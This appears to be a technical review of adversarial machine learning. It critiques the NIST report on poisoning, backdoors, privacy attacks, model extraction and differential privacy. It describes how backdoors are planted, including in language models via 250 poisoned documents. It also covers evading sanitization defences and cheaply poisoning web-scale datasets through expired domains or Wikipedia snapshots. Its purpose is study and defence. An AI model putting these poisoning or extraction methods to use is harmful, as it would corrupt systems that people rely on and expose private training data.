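The backdoor partly survived when Gu and colleagues retrained the last layers of a US traffic-sign model on clean Swedish signs. This model had a different backdoor, which made it assign any sign with the trigger to a randomly chosen wrong class. After retraining, the model correctly classified 74.9% of clean Swedish signs and 61.6% of those with the trigger. When the researchers multiplied the weights of the neurons that responded to the trigger by 20 before retraining, accuracy on signs with the trigger fell to 45.1%, but accuracy on clean signs also fell, to 68.3%.

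Later researchers also built clean-label backdoors, which typically need more poisoned samples. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023), Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues compared attacks on CIFAR-10 models that classified about 87% of images without the trigger correctly. When relabelled images made up 1.5% of the training set, accuracy on images with the trigger fell to 20% in one set-up and 50% in another. Clean-label images lowered it only to 76% when they made up the same share of the training set, and to 42% when they made up 5%.

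Triggers have also become harder to recognise. Functional triggers spread across the whole image or change with each input. Researchers have also used natural-looking reflections, sunglasses, earrings and pieces of code from harmless Android apps as triggers.

### Finding and removing backdoors

Sanitization looks for training samples whose internal representations differ from those of other samples with the same label. Vassilev and colleagues say it works better when the attacker controls a fairly large share of the data. But in tests by Khaddaj and colleagues, Activation Clustering, one such method, had almost no effect against relabelled images, whether these images made up 1.5% or 5% of the training set.

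Trigger reconstruction tries to recover a backdoor's trigger from the trained model. The best-known method, NeuralCleanse, searches for a small pattern that makes the model assign almost any image to a particular class. If one class needs a much smaller pattern than the others, that pattern is probably a trigger. Model inspection examines the network as a whole. Xu and colleagues, for example, trained thousands of clean and backdoored models and used them to train another classifier to tell the two apart, which takes a lot of computation. If the developer finds a backdoor, pruning neurons or retraining on clean data may remove it. Poison forensics traces an attack noticed after deployment back to the training samples that caused it.

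Most of these methods were designed for image classifiers and fixed triggers. A search for one small patch will miss a trigger with no fixed shape or position. Severi and colleagues found that two common sanitization methods, including Activation Clustering, did not work against clean-label backdoors in malware classifiers.

### A vote with a guarantee

Certified defences do not need to identify the poisoned samples. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) divides the training set into k parts, assigning each sample by its content alone. It trains a separate model on each part and combines their predictions by vote. Inserting or deleting one sample changes only one part, and therefore at most one vote.

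Suppose that 50 models judge an email, and 35 vote "spam" and 15 "legitimate". Every vote that switches narrows the gap by two, because one side loses a vote and the other gains it. After nine insertions or deletions the result is at worst 26 to 24, so the answer is still "spam". A tenth could produce a tie. In general, the number of changes that the vote can certainly withstand is

(n₁ − n₂ − t) / 2, rounded down,

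where n₁ and n₂ are the votes for the two leading labels, and t is 0 if a tie would go to the winner and 1 if it would not. Here the answer is ten or nine. Altering an existing sample counts as two changes, a deletion and an insertion, so a guarantee against nine changes covers only four altered samples.

The guarantee lowers accuracy because each model is trained on so little data. On CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, a vote of 50 models was right 70.2% of the time. For half of the test images, the vote was both right and certified against nine changes to the training data. With 250 models, accuracy fell to 55.7% and the corresponding guarantee fell to five changes. On handwritten digits, which are much easier to classify, 1,200 models reached 95.9% accuracy and a guarantee of 448 changes.

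*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) explains that the vote also protects against backdoors, provided that the trigger would not fool models trained on clean data. Finite Aggregation, from *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning* (2022), strengthens the guarantees by using each sample in several models. Better voting schemes may not add much more. According to *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022), if its conjecture is true, both methods are within a constant factor of the best possible defence for large datasets, as long as the underlying models learn from as little data as possible.

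### Backdoors that look like ordinary features

Khaddaj and colleagues argue that no method can detect backdoors in general without assumptions about the data or the attack. They pasted hats onto some of the cat photographs in the ImageNet dataset without changing the labels. The trained model then tended to classify other pictures as cats when they added a hat. Nobody could tell from the dataset alone whether an attacker had added the hats or the cats were wearing them when photographed. The researchers also made an ordinary ImageNet model, trained on unaltered data, label a photograph "tennis ball" by adding a tennis ball to it.

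This argument rests on examples, but it explains why each defence fails where it does. Sanitization assumes that poisoned samples look different from clean ones inside the network, and trigger reconstruction assumes something about the trigger's size or shape. *EX-RAY* (2021) offers a way to distinguish planted backdoors from natural ones by comparing the features in a trigger with those that normally separate the two classes. This method also relies on an assumption that a careful attacker could try to violate.

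Khaddaj and colleagues prefer to assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. They define a feature's strength as the increase in the model's output, on inputs with that feature, when the training set contains one more example of it:

strength at k examples = output with k + 1 examples − output with k examples.

The researchers reason that if a natural feature were stronger than the trigger, an attacker could use that feature instead, and a defence would have no basis for singling out the trigger. To estimate strengths, they trained 100,000 models on random subsets of CIFAR-10 for each of eight attacks. They then removed the samples with the highest scores and retrained. Accuracy on images with the trigger rose to between 83% and 85% in every case, while accuracy on clean images fell by about two or three percentage points. In one case the assumption failed at first because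 there were so many poisoned images that adding another made no difference. The method worked only after the researchers used smaller subsets. Training 100,000 models to check one dataset would be too expensive for most developers.

### Model poisoning

An attacker can also change the model directly. Most research on these attacks concerns federated learning, in which a server combines updates from many clients. Suppose eight honest clients propose lowering a parameter by 0.2, and two attackers propose raising it by 5. If the server averages the updates, the parameter rises by 0.84.

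Robust aggregation rules are designed to exclude such updates. A simple one might discard any proposal more than 0.3 away from the median, which here would remove both attackers' proposals. But attackers who know the rule can propose raising the parameter by 0.1, which is just close enough to be kept. The average is then −0.14 instead of −0.2, and they can repeat this in every round. Real attacks do the same with whole models by searching for the most harmful update that the server's rule allows. Vassilev and colleagues conclude that motivated attackers can bypass these rules. Limiting the size of each update helps to some extent, but usually lowers accuracy.

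To ruin a federated model for everyone, attackers usually need to control a large percentage of the clients. Planting a backdoor takes fewer clients, but the backdoor mostly fades if they stop taking part regularly. It lasts longer if the attacker puts it in parameters that the model rarely uses.

In supply-chain poisoning, the attacker supplies the model or the code that trains it. The Dropout Attack manipulates only the random choices made by dropout, a common technique that switches off randomly chosen neurons during training. This can make the model worse at recognising selected classes. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) describes backdoors that leave a model looking exactly like an honestly trained one, but let anyone with a secret key make it misclassify an input by changing the input slightly. Even proof that the trainer followed the agreed procedure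 would not rule out these backdoors, because the trainer could still manipulate the randomness. Vassilev and colleagues call resistance to supply-chain poisoning "a critical open problem", and these results suggest that inspecting the finished model will not solve it.

### Known cases

Vassilev and colleagues list three real poisoning incidents. In 2016, Microsoft released a chatbot named Tay on Twitter and took it down within a day after users taught it to misbehave. At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to try to train Gmail's spam filter to let their later messages through. In the third incident, someone submitted many slightly different samples of one ransomware family to a virus-sharing platform, which caused VirusTotal, a service that identifies malicious files, to misclassify that family.

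Tay generated text, so only the Gmail and VirusTotal cases concern predictive models. All three systems kept learning from material that outsiders sent them after release, so the attackers did not need to break into anything. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014) had already pointed out that classifiers retrained on data collected during use can be poisoned.

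### How hard poisoning is in practice

Vassilev and colleagues write that poisoning is difficult in the real world because the attacker needs control over the training process. But a few pages earlier they cite *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023), which Hyrum Anderson, one of the report's authors, also co-wrote. That paper describes an attacker who controls only a few web pages.

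Many large image datasets are lists of web addresses with captions, and each developer downloads the images separately. Some of the domain names have expired since the lists were compiled, so an attacker can buy them and serve different images. Carlini and colleagues calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of either of two datasets with hundreds of millions of images. Wikipedia takes regular snapshots at predictable times, so an attacker could poison datasets built from them by editing a page just before a snapshot. Moderators might undo the edit within minutes, but it would remain in the snapshot.

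To test the effect of poisoning, researchers replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of a 400-million-image dataset, then used it to train a model that matches images with captions and can also classify images. In 60% of trials, the model gave a chosen image the wrong label the researchers had intended. Checking every image against a published cryptographic fingerprint would block this attack, but it would also reject images that a website had merely resized. The researchers looked for signs that anyone had bought web domains to poison two of the datasets they studied and found none.

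The NIST report's remark is therefore reasonable for a company that collects and labels its own data but too reassuring for one that trains on images from the open web. Such attacks may be rare because few people have had a reason to try them.

Evidence from language models supports this. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), including Xander Davies, another author of the NIST report, trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They planted a backdoor that made the models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. At every model size, 250 poisoned documents were enough, but 100 were not. For the largest model, 250 documents were only 0.00016% of the training text. Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker would need a fixed percentage of the data, which would make larger models harder to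 poison.

Souly and colleagues did not test spam filters or image classifiers, so their figure of 250 documents does not carry over to predictive AI. How much data an attacker must poison there seems to depend mostly on the attacker's goal. Ruining a classifier for everyone can take a large share of the training data, but 126 images were enough to damage a classifier's performance on one group of images in CIFAR-10, and 1,000 out of 400 million could change the label a model gave one picture. Certified voting would struggle even with attacks this small. A vote of k models can withstand at most k/2 changes, so a guarantee against 126 inserted images would take at least 252 models, and a vote of 250 classified only 55.7% of CIFAR-10 images correctly.

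## Privacy attacks: learning about the training data or the model

Among privacy attacks, data reconstruction, membership inference and property inference reveal something about the training data, while model extraction reveals the model's architecture or parameters. Attacks on the training data need different defences from attacks on the model.

### Recovering records from published totals

Reconstruction attacks began with ordinary statistics, where published summaries can reveal individual people's data. Suppose a woman and two men live on a street, and a statistics office publishes that the average and median age of all three are both 36 and that the men's average age is 30. The three ages add up to 108 and the men's to 60, so the woman is 48. The median of three ages is one of them, so one man is 36 and the other is 24.

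Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim showed that an office can't protect its data by adding small errors to its answers if an attacker can ask enough questions. Suppose each of n people has a secret "yes" or "no", and an attacker may ask how many people in any group have a "yes". Each answer can be wrong by up to E. The attacker asks about every possible group, then looks for any list of n guesses that fits all the answers to within E.

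Some people whose true value is "yes" may be marked "no" on the list. The true count of "yes" values in this group is the group's size, and the list's count is zero. Both counts are within E of the office's answer, so the group has at most 2E members. The same argument covers people wrongly marked "yes", so the list has at most 4E mistakes in total. With 1,000 people and answers that are off by at most 5, the attacker gets at least 980 people right.

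Asking about every possible group among n people takes 2ⁿ questions, which is infeasible for 1,000 people, but later methods need only a polynomial number. Vassilev and colleagues report that the US Census Bureau ran a large study of how well someone could reconstruct individual records from census data. The study motivated the bureau to use differential privacy, a defence explained below, in the 2020 Census.

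### Model inversion and memorization

A classifier's parameters summarise many records, as published totals do. In model inversion, introduced by Fredrikson and colleagues, the attacker searches for an input that makes the model highly confident in a chosen class. The model has learned the features that members of the class share, and the search adds those features, so the result looks like a typical member rather than a particular training record. This can still be a serious leak. In a face recogniser, each class is one person, so a typical member of the class is a recognisable picture of that person.

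Other attacks recover actual training samples, but the attacker needs to know more. Balle and colleagues trained a second network to recover one sample from a model, assuming that the attacker already had all the other training samples. Haim and colleagues recovered samples using only the parameters of a network that sorts inputs into two classes, and later work extended their method to simple networks with more than two classes.

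These attacks work partly because neural networks memorize training data. Zhang and colleagues showed that networks can learn a dataset with random labels, where there is no pattern to find. Vitaly Feldman then proved that a model may have to memorize some labels to be as accurate as possible. For example, if a spam filter's training data include only one message from a certain small bank, remembering that message may be the only way to classify the bank's next message correctly. Preventing all memorization would therefore make a model less accurate on some rare cases.

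### Membership inference

Membership inference reveals only whether a particular record was in the training data, but that alone can be harmful. If a model was trained only on patients with a rare disease, learning that someone's record was in the training data reveals that they have the disease.

Researchers define success through a game. A challenger trains a model, then tosses a coin to decide whether to pick a record from the training data or a fresh one from the same source. The attacker receives the record with its correct label, can query the model and draw more data from the source, and has to guess whether the record came from the training data.

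The simplest attack, by Yeom and colleagues, uses the fact that training lowers the loss on training records. It guesses "member" whenever the loss is below a fixed threshold, such as the average training loss. The attack can mistake easy records for members, since a clear photograph of a horse, for example, has a low loss whether or not the model trained on it.

Shokri and colleagues introduced shadow models, which the attacker trains for the same task as the target. The attacker knows which records each shadow model saw, and trains another classifier to tell outputs on seen records from outputs on unseen ones. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, used shadow models to test each record separately. Their Likelihood Ratio Attack, or LiRA, trains half of the shadow models with the record and half without it. It takes each model's confidence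 p in the correct label and converts it to

φ = log(p / (1 − p)),

because these values roughly follow a bell curve. The attacker fits one curve to each half, queries the target model, and computes

Λ = (likelihood of the target's φ under the "with" curve) / (likelihood under the "without" curve).

Suppose the target's φ is 5, a confidence of 99.3%. For an unusual photograph, φ might average 6 in models trained on it and 2 in the others, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. Λ is about 55, so the photograph was probably in the training data. For an easy photograph, the averages might be 6 and 5.5. Λ is then about 0.7, so the same confidence is almost no evidence either way. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, a 2024 paper that builds on LiRA, also reports that setting a separate threshold for each record greatly improves membership inference.

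LiRA is practical for small models. Carlini's team trained 256 shadow models for CIFAR-10 at six minutes each, or about a day in total. They also built a version that trains only the "without" models, before the attacker knows which record to test, and it performed only slightly worse.

### Why average accuracy misleads

The true-positive rate is the share of members that an attack correctly identifies, and the false-positive rate is the share of non-members that it wrongly labels as members. Carlini and colleagues compared attacks by their true-positive rates at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Their datasets included CIFAR-100, which has small photographs in 100 classes, and the text collection WikiText-103.

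| Attack | Average accuracy, CIFAR-10 | True positives, CIFAR-10 | True positives, CIFAR-100 | True positives, WikiText-103 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss threshold (Yeom) | 59.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Shadow models (Shokri) | 59.6% | 0.3% | 1.6% | – |
| Outliers only (Long) | 53.5% | 2.2% | 4.7% | – |
| LiRA | 63.8% | 8.4% | 27.6% | 1.4% |

The loss threshold seems clearly better than guessing on CIFAR-10, but it is more reliable at identifying images that were not in the training data, which is rarely what an attacker wants to know. Among the 1% of images with the lowest losses, where its predictions of membership should be most reliable, only 48% were members. Among the 1% with the highest losses, none were members.

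Average accuracy does not show this difference. An attack that exposes 0.1% of users with certainty and guesses about everyone else has the same accuracy as one that is right 50.05% of the time about each user, but only the first threatens anyone's privacy.

Vassilev and colleagues praise LiRA for its area under the curve, a score that averages over all false-positive rates. "Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles", which introduced LiRA, rejects that measure because it counts rates far too high to be useful. The NIST report also correctly describes the loss threshold and shadow models as similar at low false-positive rates, but the table shows that both find almost no members at those rates.

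Even with LiRA, the share of accusations that are correct depends on how many candidates are members. The CIFAR-10 test had 25,000 members and 25,000 non-members, so the attack would flag about 2,100 members and 25 non-members. If an attacker tested a million people of whom 1,000 were members, the same rates would give 84 correct accusations and 999 false ones. With a stricter threshold that lowered the false-positive rate to 0.001%, LiRA still found 2.2% of CIFAR-10 members. Among the million people, those rates would give 22 correct accusations and about 10 false ones.

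A developer may be able to estimate the danger from a LiRA attack without running it. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) reports that LiRA's success is strongly related to the ratio between a model's loss on test data and its loss on training data. Monitoring this ratio takes little compute, but because it is averaged over the whole dataset, it cannot show which individuals are most exposed.

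### Property inference

In property inference, the attacker tries to learn a fact about the training data as a whole, such as the share of records that come from women. The attacker can train some models on data with one share and some on data with another, then check which group the target model resembles. In one case, a classifier trained on bitcoin logs revealed whether the machines that produced the logs had been patched against two processor flaws. Chaudhuri and colleagues recovered the exact share of records with a given property. An attacker who can also poison the training data can make these attacks more accurate.

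### Copying a model

In 2016, Tramèr and colleagues copied models from several online prediction services. The method is easy to see with logistic regression, which computes its confidence p from

log(p / (1 − p)) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b.

The attacker chooses the inputs x and sees p, so each query gives a linear equation in the unknown weights w and the constant b. A spam filter with 1,000 inputs has 1,001 unknowns, and 1,001 well-chosen queries are enough to solve for them.

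Algebra also works on neural networks that use the common ReLU function, max(0, z). Each neuron outputs zero until z becomes positive, so the network's output is made of straight pieces with a bend wherever a neuron switches on. Suppose a neuron computes max(0, 2x₁ − x₂ − 1) and the network multiplies the result by 3. When the neuron switches on, the output's slope changes by 6 in the x₁ direction and −3 in the x₂ direction, which reveals the ratio of the neuron's two weights, 2 to −1.

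Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, used this method to copy networks with one hidden layer. Copies with up to 50,000 parameters gave the same label as the original on all 10,000 test images of handwritten digits. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, extended the attack to deeper networks by solving one layer at a time. They also copied a 100,000-parameter network with one hidden layer, and the copy's output was never off by more than about 3 parts in 100 million. This took about 3 million queries and less than an hour. The attacker had to know the architecture, be able to send any input, and receive the raw output at 64-bit precision.

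In learning-based extraction, the attacker collects unlabelled examples, has the target model label some of them, and trains a new model on those labels. On CIFAR-10, Jagielski's team reached 88.0% accuracy with only 250 queries and 93.3% with 4,000, compared with 95.8% for the target. But the copies' mistakes differ from the target's. In another experiment, copies trained with the same random settings as the target still agreed with it on only 93.7% of test images.

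Side-channel attacks exploit the hardware a model runs on. Batina and colleagues recovered simple networks from a chip's electromagnetic emissions. Rakin and colleagues used Rowhammer, which disturbs memory cells by repeatedly accessing neighbouring ones, to help extract larger image classifiers.

### What the hardness results prove

Vassilev and colleagues write that exact extraction is impossible and that even extracting a functionally equivalent model is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm can do it efficiently in every case. They cite Jagielski and colleagues for both statements, but only the first matches that paper.

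Exact extraction of a model's parameters is impossible because different parameters can produce the same outputs. For example, doubling a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights is a change that cannot be detected by querying the model. This doesn't matter to an attacker, because a functionally equivalent copy gives the same output as the original for every input. The NIST report describes such a copy as having "similar performance", which is a much weaker requirement than identical outputs.

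The NP-hardness theorem concerns deciding whether two networks are equivalent when the weights of both are already known, rather than extraction. For extraction, Jagielski and colleagues proved that some networks require an enormous number of queries. A network with 3k hidden neurons can output zero on all but about 1 in pᵏ of its inputs, where p is the number of values each input feature can take. With 256 values and only 30 neurons, an attacker might need 256¹⁰ queries, or about 10²⁴, to find the inputs that produce a nonzero output.

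The theorem is consistent with the successful attacks, some of which are in the same paper, because it is about the hardest networks anyone could build. Ordinary training tends to produce neurons that switch on and off often enough for an attacker to find the bends. Even a copy that missed one hidden response would agree with the original almost everywhere.

Later work has found a milder form of the problem in trained networks, mainly when the attacker sees only the final label. *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2024) reports that earlier researchers considered label-only output a defence against functionally equivalent extraction, and sets out to challenge that view. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (2024) presented an attack whose running time was supposed to grow only polynomially with the network's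 size. But Ito, Miura and Todo (2025), in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, found that some neurons in deep trained networks are on for almost every input, and that finding an input that switches them off becomes exponentially harder with depth. The researchers got round this by recovering those neurons' effects from the next layer, which gives a copy that is correct as long as the neurons stay on.

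By September 2026 the same team could copy small trained networks from labels alone. In *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, Ito, Miura and Todo (2026) attacked networks with four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons each. The copies gave the same label as the originals on over 98% of random-noise inputs, but the figure may not hold for real images. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) made label-only extraction several orders of magnitude faster and applied it to LeNet-5, a small image classifier. Deeper networks remain difficult to copy even when the attacker sees more than labels. *Navigating the Deep* (2025) extracted eight-layer networks with eight neurons per layer, but the copies had very low error on only 73% of the input space.

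These results show that the NIST report's statement about NP-hardness does not mean models are safe from copying. But the networks in these results are far smaller than the 193-million-parameter image classifier that Jagielski's team targeted with a learning-based attack. Learning-based copying is probably the more immediate threat to a company that sells predictions from a large model.

### Differential privacy

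An algorithm A satisfies differential privacy with parameters ε and δ if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible outputs,

P[A(D) is in S] ≤ e^ε · P[A(D′) is in S] + δ.

A small ε means that the two datasets produce any given output with nearly the same probability. The δ term allows for a small chance that this protection fails.

For a simple count, such as the number of people with a disease, one person can change the true answer by at most 1. Adding random noise from a Laplace distribution with scale 1/ε then satisfies the definition with δ = 0. Each answer uses up some privacy, and 100 answers at ε = 0.1 add up to ε = 10. An office with a fixed total ε therefore has to give fewer answers or noisier ones, which blocks the Dinur–Nissim attack.

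The limit on membership inference follows directly from the definition. Let D contain the target record and D′ lack it, and let S be all the models for which the attacker would answer "member". The probability on the left is then the true-positive rate, and the one on the right is the false-positive rate:

true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ.

At a false-positive rate of 1%, with δ = 0, an ε of 1 limits the true-positive rate to 2.7%. At ε = 4.6 the limit is about 100%, so it no longer restricts the true-positive rate. Vassilev and colleagues give ε = 19.61 for the 2020 Census, which makes e^ε about 330 million, so the formula gives no useful limit at any realistic false-positive rate. That doesn't prove that the census data leak. The definition covers the worst case, and real attackers may be far less successful, but the formula doesn't guarantee it.

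### Training with noise and testing the result

DP-SGD is the most widely used method for training a model with differential privacy. It computes a gradient for each example in a batch and shortens any longer than a fixed length C before averaging them, which limits each example's influence. It then adds Gaussian noise in proportion to C. With C = 1 and a batch of 100, one example can move the average by at most 0.01, and the noise hides much of that effect. The developer adds up the privacy loss over all the training steps to get a final ε.

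The noise and the shortened gradients also make the model less accurate. Accuracy is likely to fall most on rare examples, because the data contains few similar ones, and Feldman showed that memorization helps in these cases. The mathematical analysis often overestimates the privacy loss, so a developer who relies on it alone may add more noise than necessary. In practice, many developers choose a large ε instead and don't know exactly how much privacy it provides.

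Privacy auditing tries to measure it. The auditor plants artificial, easily recognised records, known as canaries, in some training runs, then tests how well an attack can detect them. Rearranging the formula above gives

ε ≥ ln((true-positive rate − δ) / false-positive rate).

If an audit found 8.4% true positives at 0.1% false positives, as LiRA did on CIFAR-10, ε would have to be at least 4.4, apart from sampling error. A developer who had claimed ε = 1 would know that the proof or the code was wrong. An audit can disprove a privacy claim but can't confirm it, because a better attack might reveal more leakage. Early audits required many training runs, but Steinke and colleagues reduced this to one by planting many random canaries at once. Vassilev and colleagues recommend using audits alongside the mathematical analysis.

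### Gaps that differential privacy leaves

Differential privacy does not prevent model extraction, because it hides the influence of single records, not the function the model computes. It also does not reliably stop property inference, as several papers cited in the NIST report found. Removing one woman's record hardly changes the share of women in a large dataset, so an algorithm can hide her presence and still reveal the share. The guarantee extends to groups but weakens with their size, since a group of 1,000 records multiplies ε by 1,000.

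A provider can defend against extraction by limiting queries, watching for suspicious ones or returning less information. Vassilev and colleagues warn that determined attackers can get round such measures. How well the measures work depends on the attack. A cap of 100,000 queries would stop the 3-million-query algebraic attack but not the learning-based one, which needed only a few thousand on CIFAR-10. The learning-based attack can also use ordinary photographs, so its queries look like a customer's. Returning scores for only the top five classes made almost no difference when Jagielski and colleagues attacked the large image classifier, although it would have defeated their algebraic method.

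Machine unlearning lets people have their records removed from a trained model. Exact unlearning retrains the model without the record, from scratch or from a saved earlier version, which can take a lot of computation. Approximate unlearning adjusts the model's parameters to cancel the record's influence, which takes less computation but gives a weaker guarantee. Both methods protect only people who request removal, and neither helps against an attacker who copied the model beforehand.
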